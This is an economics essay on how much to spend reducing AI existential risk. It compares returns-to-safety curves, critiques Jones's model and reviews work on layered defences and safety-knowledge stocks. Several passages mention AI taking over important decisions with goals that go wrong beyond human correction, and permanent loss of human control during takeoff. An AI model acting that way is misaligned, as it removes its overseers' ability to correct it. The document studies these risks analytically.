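Because every parameter is uncertain, Jones also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which solves the model for 10 million random draws of the parameters. He draws the baseline risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, and does the same for φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years.

| Version of the simulation | Average spending (% of GDP a year) | Runs with zero spending (%) | Runs with at least 1% of GDP (%) |
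|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1 | 33.1 | 65.1 |
| One future generation counts | 18.4 | 15.0 | 84.2 |
| Baseline risk drawn from 0 to 10% | 20.7 | 12.8 | 86.5 |

In the main version, optimal spending falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of runs, so spending is almost always either not worthwhile at all or worthwhile on a large scale. Because the curve's slope at zero is finite, even the first dollar may not be worth spending. Jones approximates the condition for zero spending to be best as ξT × willingness to pay < 1, where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Willingness to pay is 0.6 in the baseline, which makes the left side 3. Cutting φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline value would make zero spending best.

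The average of 8.1 percent is about half of the baseline figure, although the baseline values lie at or near the middle of the ranges. Draws with a low φ, ξ or δ0 reduce spending to zero, and draws with high values don't raise it enough to offset this, because returns diminish and ξ is already close to its peak.

These figures have stayed stable across versions. Jones's January 2025 draft has the same function and baseline result. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, gives the same headline numbers but changes the timing of the risk from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, also reports an average slightly above 8 percent and zero spending in about a third of the scenarios.

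### A check in dollars

The baseline result, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, fails a simple cost-benefit check. The spending adds up to about $134,000 per person, for a cut in risk worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. Spending a single year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at the same value of life. Even the first dollar, spent where the curve is steepest, returns only about 40 cents.

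The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, while s is the share of GDP that society pays in each of ten years. His equation therefore includes all ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. He makes the same mistake in his approximate solution, where he puts willingness to pay at 60 percent of one year's GDP, subtracts 20 percentage points for imperfect effectiveness, and treats the remaining 40 percent as the share of GDP to spend every year for a decade.

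Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The best level of spending is then zero in the baseline, and about 2.7 percent of GDP a year, instead of 29.5, if one future generation counts. Because the baseline risk and the value of life affect the result only through their product, Jones's figures of 15.8 and 8.3 percent are correct for baseline risks of 10 and 5 percent, respectively. The Monte Carlo figures have the same problem, and most draws give zero spending once it is corrected.

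Heavy spending is still justified for anyone who accepts AI researchers' risk estimates. In a survey that Jones cites, with more than 2,500 respondents, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the model does not support his stronger claim that a 1 percent risk to people alive today is enough to justify heavy spending. Whatever the units, spending rises and then falls as effectiveness increases, and the risk that cannot be removed does not affect how much to spend.

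### A slower approach to the floor

An exponential gets close to its floor quickly. A common alternative is the hyperbolic form, in which the reduction in risk is proportional to x/(K + x):

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·K/(K + x).

K is the amount of spending that removes half of the removable risk. Biochemists use the same function to model the speed of enzyme reactions. The function is also the previous section's shifted power law with a = 1 and b = K, plus a floor.

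The figures below measure total spending in years of GDP. In both curves, spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, as in Jones's baseline.

| Total spending (years of GDP) | Exponential: share removed | Hyperbolic: share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 99 | practically 100% | 99% |

Spending another year's GDP halves the distance to the floor on the exponential curve, while each halving on the hyperbolic curve requires K + x to double. Removing 99 percent of the removable risk therefore takes 6.6 years of GDP on the exponential curve and 99 on the hyperbolic.

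When a tenth of the removable risk is left, the exponential curve's marginal return is a tenth of its starting value, while the hyperbolic curve's is a hundredth, because it is proportional to the square of the remaining fraction. The hyperbolic curve starts out about 44 percent steeper, so its marginal return is higher at very low spending, but it drops below the exponential's before the halfway point.

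A society on the hyperbolic curve that had spent three years of GDP would still face a quarter of the removable risk, but further spending would reduce it so little that people might conclude they had reached the floor. A curve that saturates slowly is hard to distinguish from a low φ by its slope alone.

### What the floor could stand for

Some of the risk comes from people the spender cannot influence. Chevalier expects that if rich countries pay for AI safety research, others may leave the cost to them. If rich countries instead restrict AI development, countries that value the immediate economic gains more may respond by taking greater risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise warns that a solution to the race between one country's developers would fail if other countries did not cooperate. φ therefore depends on who is spending. The United States acting alone faces a higher floor than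 a coalition of all the countries that develop AI, even if both use the same safety methods.

The floor also rises as more people gain access to a dangerous technology, unless something else stops those who would misuse it. Jones thinks controlling advanced AI may prove harder than preventing nuclear war, and asks in Gilson's article whether anyone could guarantee safety "if eight billion people had access to the red button".

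A floor can also represent a problem that may have no solution. Growiec and Prettner write that nobody yet knows whether a very capable AI can be aligned with human goals. Suppose there is an even chance that it can, in which case spending can remove the whole risk, and an even chance that it can't, in which case spending removes nothing. Averaging the two cases gives exactly Jones's curve with φ at 0.5. The floor in that curve reflects present ignorance, and research could reveal that the true φ is 0 or 1. A society that learned the answer early would either stop spending or aim to remove the whole risk, but a model with a single decision includes neither response.

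Safety work that prevents only one kind of failure also leaves a floor. In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI causes a catastrophe if it becomes able to do all human work, takes over the important decisions, and has goals that either are wrong from the start or go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. If each of these four steps has a probability of one half when it becomes relevant, the total risk is 18.75 percent, of which 12.5 points come from goals that are wrong from the start. If safety work eliminates that failure but does nothing about the later one, the risk falls only to 12.5 percent. The later failure's contribution doubles from 6.25 points, because AI whose goals would have been wrong from the start can now go wrong later.

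Asteroids show that risk can become removable even for natural hazards, which look like the clearest case of a fixed floor. Chevalier says serious American work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. She thinks the chance of deflecting an asteroid detected years in advance may eventually come close to one, and guesses that the programme has already permanently halved the risk of devastating impacts. On a curve drawn in 2000, most of that risk would have been part of the floor.

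Chevalier also uses the asteroid programme to test whether governments spend as much as the value of life implies they should. She puts the yearly probability of an impact fatal to the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. Halving that probability for ten years costs about $3 billion and saves about 4,000 American lives on average, or about $0.75 million per life. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now, so by this standard the country spends far too little. But her calculation assumes constant returns, and she notes that if returns diminish, the implied value of a life is higher. Inferring how much people value safety from what they spend therefore requires knowing how risk falls with spending, as does inferring the right spending from the value of life.

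### What the money would buy

The equation assumes that a society can buy any quantity of safety. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions this in his comments on Jones's paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023). (The title slide is dated 2023, although Jones's paper dates from 2025.) For Covid, he finds the costs well defined and the deaths clearly attributable. For AI, he considers the risk more speculative and the nature of the investment less clear. Jones also leaves the matter open. He ends his slides by asking which strategies would work, and suggests slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medicine.

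Both suggestions change AI development itself, which raises Lashkari's other objection. He asks whether investment in safety can be separated from the intensity of AI development, since most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 affect development too. In a 2024 paper, Jones modelled the intensity of AI use, with more use bringing both more growth and more danger. His 2025 paper takes AI development as given and lets society choose only its safety spending. A rule that delays a dangerous system belongs in both models, since part of the fall in risk comes from the delay, and the rule's cost includes the growth lost in the meantime. Attributing the whole fall in risk to safety spending would overstate α, and leaving out the lost growth would understate the cost of safety.

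Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP at the time, so Jones's baseline figure would mean spending about sixteen times as much on AI safety as on AI. Laboratories could hardly absorb that much research money, so much of the spending would have to take the form of forgone output. Lashkari sketches a model in which society chooses the pace of development and the amount of safety spending together, and revises both as it learns more. Gan also treats pace and safety research as separate choices.

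Spending could even raise the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asks how much each dollar reduces risk, and would be very concerned if an institution decided to spend $100 billion a year. The commenter cites the many people working on AI risk who accuse one another of making it worse through badly planned interventions. Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, straightforward to justify. He assumes that more spending always lowers risk, so his model allows for wasted money but cannot represent spending that does harm.

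### Pricing the removal of the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner avoid these difficulties by asking what a planner acting for humanity would pay to eliminate the risk from AI, which requires no curve. They calculate the value of the future with and without the risk, and the difference is the most that removing the risk could be worth. Jones's introduction gives a simple version, in which eliminating a 1 percent risk to a life worth $10 million is worth $100,000. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay large amounts even when the catastrophe is unlikely. The summary of *The Economics of p(doom)* on the forum LessWrong contrasts these "really massive" amounts with current spending, which it puts at close to zero.

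The most a society would pay to remove all of the risk is an upper limit on sensible spending. It does not determine a budget, because that amount may not be enough to remove even a tenth of the risk, but it can rule out some plans. In Jones's baseline, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP, so a plan to spend 1.58 years of GDP on removing a third of it cannot be right.

Growiec and Prettner use a saturating curve for the danger rather than the protection. In one of their scenarios, the yearly hazard from AI rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent a year and moderately high aversion to risk, the planner accepts AI only if that limit is below about 0.009 percent a year.

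In Jones's model, the floor does not affect how much to spend on safety, but it can determine whether the technology is worth building at all. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk cannot be reduced to zero. Jones's baseline floor of 0.5 percent is above the planner's limit of 0.28 percent for a one-off risk, so this planner would refuse the AI however much it could spend on safety. That decision depends on the benefits of AI. Jones summarises his 2024 paper as finding that even very risk-averse people would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI also halved mortality rates.

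## Why returns diminish: unknown difficulty, unequal opportunities and layered defences

The exponential, the power law and the floor have so far been assumptions about the shape of the curve relating risk to spending. Each also follows from assumptions about the work the money pays for, such as how hard a problem is, how much projects differ in quality, and how safeguards combine.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

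Some problems need solving only once, and nobody knows the cost even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a series of essays about such problems around 2014, with examples including economical fusion power and a concrete description of human values. He supposes that each problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that anything less achieves nothing. The true curve of success against spending is then a single step. For a funder who doesn't know where the step is, expected success rises smoothly with spending, and the shape of the curve depends on the funder's beliefs about the difficulty.

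The simplest belief is that the cost is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value A and a highest plausible value B. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches x is then

ln(x/A) / ln(B/A).

Suppose the range runs from $10 million to $100 billion, which is four powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. The figures below assume that a solution would eliminate a 10 percent risk.

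| Total spending | Chance of a solution | Residual risk | Marginal return (points per $1 million) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $100 million | 25% | 7.5% | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| $1 billion | 50% | 5% | 0.0011 | 0.22 |
| $10 billion | 75% | 2.5% | 0.00011 | 0.43 |
| $100 billion | 100% | 0% | – | – |

The marginal return is δ0/(x·ln(B/A)), so it falls in inverse proportion to total spending. The elasticity is 1/ln(B/x), which rises as spending approaches B.

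Cotton-Barratt offers this as an approximation, since most people's beliefs about the cost of solving a hard problem would form a broad hump on a logarithmic scale, not a flat line. He suggests treating the difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range of costs has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing the true cost. For the hump he draws as an illustration, the flat approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

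Each doubling of spending that fails to solve the problem raises the chance that the next one will. That chance is 7.5 percent at the start, 15 percent after $1 billion has been spent without a solution, and 30 percent after $10 billion. The increase comes entirely from the upper limit B, since failure confines the remaining probability to a narrower range below it.

Without an upper limit, Cotton-Barratt arrives at a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). Every further doubling then has the same chance of success, however much work has already failed. If b units of past work have failed, the chance that x more units will also fail is

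(b/(b + x))^α = (1 + x/b)^(−α).

This is the shifted power law, where b now stands for past work. Its exponent is hard to judge from first principles, and Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems. He thinks most people will find it easier to name the highest plausible cost.

The logarithmic law holds only between A and B. Below A, spending achieves nothing, so in the example the first $10 million leaves the risk unchanged. Partial knowledge of a task's difficulty can also break the law inside the range. If a task combines an unknown part with routine work that will certainly cost 1,000 units, no budget under 1,000 can succeed, but success may come soon after that. If a slow but reliable method would cost 100,000 units, returns are roughly logarithmic up to about that amount, where the chance of success jumps. Some problems may also have no solution.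 If there were a one in five chance of that, each tenfold increase in spending would add 20 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 25, and the risk could not fall below 2 percent.

Searching for a good plan can produce logarithmic returns even when the problem's difficulty is known. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components. With ten options for each component, adding a component multiplies the number of plans by ten. If each component adds the same value, each gain takes about ten times as much searching as the last.

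### Fields with many problems

For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes only what a funder expects. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many problems, actual results will follow roughly the same curve, which he calls the law of logarithmic returns. The law requires that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems don't bring systematically larger benefits, and that no single discovery matters far more than the others. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the one below it and yields roughly the same total benefit, but costs ten times as much to work through.

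His numerical example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of work, and each of the others takes 5 percent more than the one before. Researchers who know the difficulties and start with the easiest problems solve 49 with 200 units of work and 80 with 1,000. Researchers who know nothing about the difficulties work on every unsolved problem equally, so they solve only 16 with 200 units and 58 with 1,000.

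Returns diminish even for the second group, because the easy problems are solved first when everyone works on everything. But they diminish more slowly than the law predicts, because the remaining effort concentrates on fewer and fewer problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems in the field, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this departure from the law matters much in practice, because work in a real field usually raises new questions.

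The effect on risk depends on how the solutions combine. If each removes the same number of percentage points, risk falls with the logarithm of spending. If each removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the result is a power law. In the example, researchers who start with the easiest problems solve about ln(1 + x/20)/ln(1.05) of them with x units of work. If each solution removes 1 percent of the remaining risk, then

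δ(x) = δ0·(1 + x/20)^(−0.21).

Cotton-Barratt uses the same reasoning to explain why manufacturers' costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles.

Other evidence for the law comes from fields whose resources have grown exponentially, where logarithmic returns would produce steady progress. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a roughly constant rate while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States shows a similar pattern. This evidence is indirect. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug development may have become more expensive for reasons other than the exhaustion of easy ideas. Deciding which discoveries count as first-rate also requires judgement.

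The law has greatly influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Its members often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, where tractability means the fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that this framework suggests roughly logarithmic returns. If one doubling would solve 10 percent of a typical problem, then a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. The framework is convenient because it makes the value of another dollar inversely proportional to the money already spent. But a young field looks attractive on this measure only if returns diminish from the beginning.

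### Funding the best projects first

Returns also diminish when funders can choose among projects of known but unequal quality. If they fund the best projects first, the marginal return at any point is the risk reduction per dollar of the next project. The shape of the returns curve therefore depends on how much money projects of each quality can absorb.

Suppose projects at each order of magnitude of quality, up to some best level, can absorb the same amount of money. Funding the best projects first then gives the exponential curve, because the marginal return falls by a factor of ten each time that amount is spent. If worse projects can absorb more money than better ones, the marginal return falls more slowly. In the table, q is the risk reduction per dollar.

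| Money that projects of quality q can absorb | Resulting curve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/q, up to a best level | Exponential |
| Proportional to 1/q^n with n between 1 and 2, up to a best level | Shifted power law |
| Proportional to 1/q² | Logarithmic |
| Proportional to 1/q^n with n above 2 | Slower than logarithmic diminution, until projects run out |

The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the relation for power laws. If the total money absorbed by projects with a return above q is proportional to q^(−α), the marginal return after spending x is proportional to x^(−1/α). Returns are logarithmic when α = 1. The post reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assumed an exponent 1/α of 0.375 in 2021 for money given through the charity evaluator GiveWell, and tends to assume logarithmic returns elsewhere. Doubling total spending lowers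 the marginal return by 23 percent under the first assumption and by 50 percent under the second.

An exponent of 0.375 may suit charities that can reach millions more people, but it can describe risk reduction only up to some level of spending. The total benefit would eventually exceed 100 percent of the risk, which is impossible. Logarithmic returns have the same problem, though they take longer to reach that limit.

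In the comments, Cotton-Barratt still favours his own model for important research breakthroughs, but says a large supply of mediocre research might make the power law a better description of what funders can buy. He adds that if other donors have already funded the best opportunities, the best remaining ones will be about equally good, so the curve will be nearly straight at first.

If funders can't rank projects at all, their expected returns don't diminish. Suppose four projects each cost $1 million and would remove 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points of risk. A funder who knows this gets 0.8 points from the first million and 0.1 from the last, while one who picks at random can expect 0.375 points from each million. The more accurately funders rank projects, the more they gain from a small budget and the faster their returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt's uninformed researchers still see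 diminishing returns because, unlike a funder who has to pay for whole projects in advance, they can work on everything at once and stop when a problem is solved.

### Uncertainty about effectiveness

Suppose the true curve is exponential, but nobody knows the effectiveness parameter k. The risk that a funder should expect is the average of δ0·e^(−kx) over the possible values of k. A common choice for an unknown positive number is a gamma distribution, with density b^a·k^(a−1)·e^(−bk)/Γ(a). Its mean is a/b, and a larger a makes it narrower relative to its mean. Leaving out δ0, the average is

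∫ e^(−kx)·b^a·k^(a−1)·e^(−bk)/Γ(a) dk
= (b^a/Γ(a)) · ∫ k^(a−1)·e^(−(b+x)k) dk
= (b^a/Γ(a)) · Γ(a)/(b + x)^a
= (1 + x/b)^(−a),

where the integrals run from zero to infinity. This is exactly the shifted power law.

The average falls more slowly than an exponential because most of the risk remaining after heavy spending comes from cases where safety work is ineffective. If a and b both equal 1, the mean of k is 1. A funder who used this mean would expect nine units of spending to leave 0.012 percent of the original risk. The correct average is 10 percent, about 800 times as much.

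As with the chance that alignment is impossible, any chance that k is zero produces a floor. Let w be the probability that safety work has no effect at all. The average is then

δ0·[w + (1 − w) × (average of e^(−kx) when k is positive)].

For any positive k, e^(−kx) never exceeds 1 and tends to zero as x grows, so its average over positive values of k also tends to zero. The residual risk therefore approaches w·δ0. A single positive value of k gives Jones's curve with φ = 1 − w, and a gamma distribution with a = 1 gives the hyperbolic curve with a floor.

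If early spending reveals the true k, later spending should follow the exponential for that value instead of the average.

### Defences in layers

Many dangers have to get past several defences before they cause a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, from response, which stops it from becoming global, and from resilience, which allows some people to survive and recover. They write the probability that a given danger causes extinction as

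p = c·g·e.

Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then gets past response, and e is the probability that it gets past resilience after getting past the other two. Since catastrophe here means extinction, a shelter lowers the probability of catastrophe as well as the loss.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p. Suppose c is 10 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 20 percent, so p is 1 percent. Lowering c by 5 percentage points halves p, but lowering g by 5 points cuts p by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times the available money could halve each probability. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 percent and hard to reduce because the damage is global from the start, so they would spend on deflection and food security instead.

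Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers. This doesn't follow from the multiplication alone. If each layer followed an exponential curve, the layer with the highest k would always give the largest proportional cut in p per dollar, so it should get the whole budget. Spreading the money makes sense when each further halving within a layer costs more than the last, which they expect to happen as the cheap measures run out.

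For example, suppose that spending x million dollars on prevention divides c by (1 + x)², while spending x million on either of the other layers divides that layer's probability by 1 + x. The first $1 million should go to prevention. After that, prevention should receive half of each additional dollar and the other two layers a quarter each. With $9 million, the best split is $5 million for prevention and $2 million for each of the other layers, which divides p by 324. An equal split divides it by 256, and spending everything on prevention divides it by only 100.

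When civilisation faces several separate catastrophes, it has to survive all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths consider two catastrophes with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first to 9 percent gives a 3.6 percent chance of surviving both, while doubling the second to 80 percent gives only 3.2 percent. Participants in their experiment divided a budget too evenly among such risks, giving too little to the most dangerous ones. The advantage of focusing on the largest risk is modest when each risk is below 10 percent. With survival chances of 90 and 99 percent, adding a percentage point to the first is worth only a tenth more than adding one to the second.

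### When defences fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much layered protection depends on the layers failing independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

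Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Take three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 percent. Now suppose that in 1 percent of cases some common condition defeats every layer, and that the other failures, which make up the rest of each layer's 10 percent, are independent. The probability that all three fail is then

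0.01 + 0.99 × (0.09/0.99)³,

which is about 1.07 percent, or more than ten times as high. Money spent on the independent failures can reduce this only to 1 percent, so the common condition acts as a floor.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and seven general ways such techniques might fail. The failures include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the loss of performance that a safety technique brings. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failures, though some share fewer than others. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate any correlations.

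They recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if they are less reliable. In the three-layer example, adding a fourth layer that fails only under the common condition would lower the risk only from 1.07 to 1 percent, whereas adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, would lower it to 0.32 percent.

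The formula p = c·g·e remains correct when failures are correlated, because g and e are already conditional on the earlier failures. But correlation makes it hard to predict how much improving one layer will reduce p. Better prevention may stop mostly ordinary dangers, leaving those that are harder to respond to. In that case g rises as c falls, and halving c reduces p by less than half. Layers can also interfere with each other directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model, but mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

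### Early increasing returns

Layered defences succeed if any one of them holds, but some safety measures work only if every part is in place, and their returns can increase at first. Suppose a solution has three parts, and each unit of spending on a part halves that part's chance of failing. If the funder divides x units equally among the parts, the chance that all three work is (1 − 2^(−x/3))³. The figures below again assume a baseline risk of 10 percent.

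| Units spent | Chance that all parts work | Residual risk | Fall from last three units (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | – |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 42% | 5.8% | 3.0 |
| 9 | 67% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| 12 | 82% | 1.8% | 1.5 |

As spending grows, risk reduction follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Returns to each part diminish from the start, so the early increase in returns comes entirely from the need for all three parts.

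On such a curve, the first dollar reduces the risk very little, so a funder who checks only whether that dollar pays for itself will never begin. The right test uses the average return, which in this example peaks at about 0.75 percentage points per unit when spending reaches eight units. If a unit costs $1 million, spending nothing is best unless the catastrophe would cost more than about $134 million. Above that figure, the best budget is at least $8 million. The forum post *Concave and convex altruism* argues more generally that a project of this kind is worth either a substantial sum or nothing, so a small change in a funder's estimates can change the decision completely. Small funders also have to coordinate, because ten who could complete one project together may achieve almost nothing if each starts a different one.

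Fixed costs have a similar effect. A laboratory has to pay for a building and equipment before it can run its first experiment. *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), by the animal welfare writer saulius, describes the difficulties of starting work on problems such as the use of live fish as bait. Nobody has built up any knowledge, and a new organisation can hire only beginners. He first saw the lack of existing work as an advantage, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. Feng similarly thinks that investment in reducing the harm done by animal products is still in a learning phase that precedes rapid gains.

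Competition usually pushes businesses past this stage. As *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains, a firm with increasing returns can expand, undercut its rivals and keep growing until its returns stop increasing. A research field has no such mechanism unless donors notice the opportunity and respond, so it may remain too small for decades. Unexploited increasing returns could therefore exist, but this argument doesn't show that they are common.

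The main reply is that uncertainty about the cost of a solution removes most of the range of spending over which marginal returns increase. For a problem that is solved once spending reaches a single threshold, the expected marginal return at any level of spending is proportional to the probability density of the threshold at that level, so it increases only while that density is rising. Suppose a funder's best guess is that a solution costs $1 billion, with beliefs that form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the funder is about two-thirds sure that the true cost is within a factor of ten of that guess, expected marginal returns increase only up to $5 million, where the chance of success is 1 percent. If the funder is equally sure that the cost is within a factor of 1.65, they increase up to about $780 million, where the chance is 31 percent.

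Early increasing returns are therefore most plausible for projects with a well-understood cost, such as building a shelter or completing a vaccine factory. For research whose cost is uncertain by orders of magnitude, expected returns should diminish almost from the start, even if the actual result is all or nothing. A known fixed cost shifts the start of the curve to the right, while an uncertain one mostly widens the range of possible thresholds.

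Evidence from young fields is limited. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones, so that quadrupling the total doubled the number of first-rate contributors. Returns in new fields therefore still diminish, but more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such counts measure progress.

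People who work on catastrophic risk disagree about how returns diminish in their own fields. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that after the cheaper reductions in existential risk, another percentage point might cost $100 billion or more. One commenter finds this plausible but not obvious for AI, because researchers have not yet settled on basic concepts and methods, and there may be no easy problems to solve first. The reply gives a best guess of logarithmic returns throughout, with perhaps slightly increasing returns over the first $100 million or the first hundred people. Another commenter says that cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety have generally assumed logarithmic returns, which shows that the assumption is common but is not independent evidence for it.

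## Safety spending as a stock of knowledge that builds up over time

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society has to pay for safety again every year. But a safety method discovered through research this year may still protect people decades later.

Economists model lasting protection as a stock that each year's work adds to. Environmental economists have used stocks since the 1970s to model catastrophes that become more likely as pollution accumulates, and Aschenbrenner's growth model includes a stock of safety technology. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the idea to AI laboratories in four working papers from 2026 that share one model. Other researchers have had little time to check them. Gan discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and says he checked all the output.

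### Risk per month and risk per step

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

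Here S is safety knowledge, and h(F) is the risk per month from using systems of capability F, since each month of use brings new opportunities for something to go wrong. The term k(F) is the risk per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate.

Slowing down adds to the risk that builds up over time but not to the risk that comes from crossing a range of capability. Suppose a laboratory faces a hazard of 0.02 per month plus 0.06 for the crossing itself. If the crossing takes three months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12. If it takes six months, the monthly risk adds up to 0.12 instead of 0.06, and the total rises to 0.18. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a case in which safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, cutting capability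 research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

Productive safety research can reverse this. At the model's baseline rate, three more months of research lower the hazard at every later level by 23 percent. The delay in the example adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard, so it is worthwhile if the remaining cumulative hazard is more than about 0.26.

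Adding one unit to S multiplies the hazard rate at every later moment by e^(−1), or about 0.37, because the factor e^(−S) applies to both kinds of risk and knowledge in the baseline model never fades. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard rate. S takes the place of kx in the exponential curve, but it lowers the hazard rate instead of the probability, and it depends on all the safety work done so far.

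A unit of knowledge therefore reduces risk more the earlier it comes. A unit gained at the start of the takeoff period multiplies the whole cumulative hazard by 0.37, while one gained near the end affects only the hazard that remains. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the second half of the capability scale, which AI crosses in the last three months, so knowledge gained before then still reduces most of the hazard.

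### From computing power to knowledge

Knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s),

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The productivity σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual share, s0, which Gan sets at 5 percent. It can depend on capability, but he keeps it constant in the baseline. The learning multiplier, y(s), gives the speed of learning at other shares:

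y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/s0).

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and could come, for example, from studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises the total speed of learning by only about a fifth. Doubling the speed requires a share of 45 percent, and devoting all computing power to safety, a twentyfold increase, multiplies it by only 2.74.

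The table shows what a year of research achieves at the baseline σ of 0.086 per month. The last column compares the later hazard with what it would be without any safety knowledge.

| Safety share of computing power | Learning multiplier | Knowledge after a year | Later hazard remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.55 | 21% |
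| 45% | 2.00 | 2.07 | 13% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.83 | 6% |

Returns diminish twice here, first from computing power to knowledge and then from knowledge to hazard.

The resulting curve lies between the exponential and the power law. Starting from no dedicated safety computing, halving the later hazard requires devoting 9 percent of computing to safety for a year. A second halving requires raising that share to 36 percent and a third to 81 percent, which are increases of 27 and 45 percentage points. On an exponential curve, every halving would require the same increase, while on a shifted power law each increase would be a fixed multiple of the one before.

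Because of the square root, the curve is vertical at a share of zero, as in Ehrlich and Yin's model, so the first bit of dedicated computing always looks worthwhile. This doesn't affect Gan's results, because he doesn't let the share fall below 5 percent.

### Fitting productivity to one judgement

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan instead derives σ from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that example, the chance of losing control over AI is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

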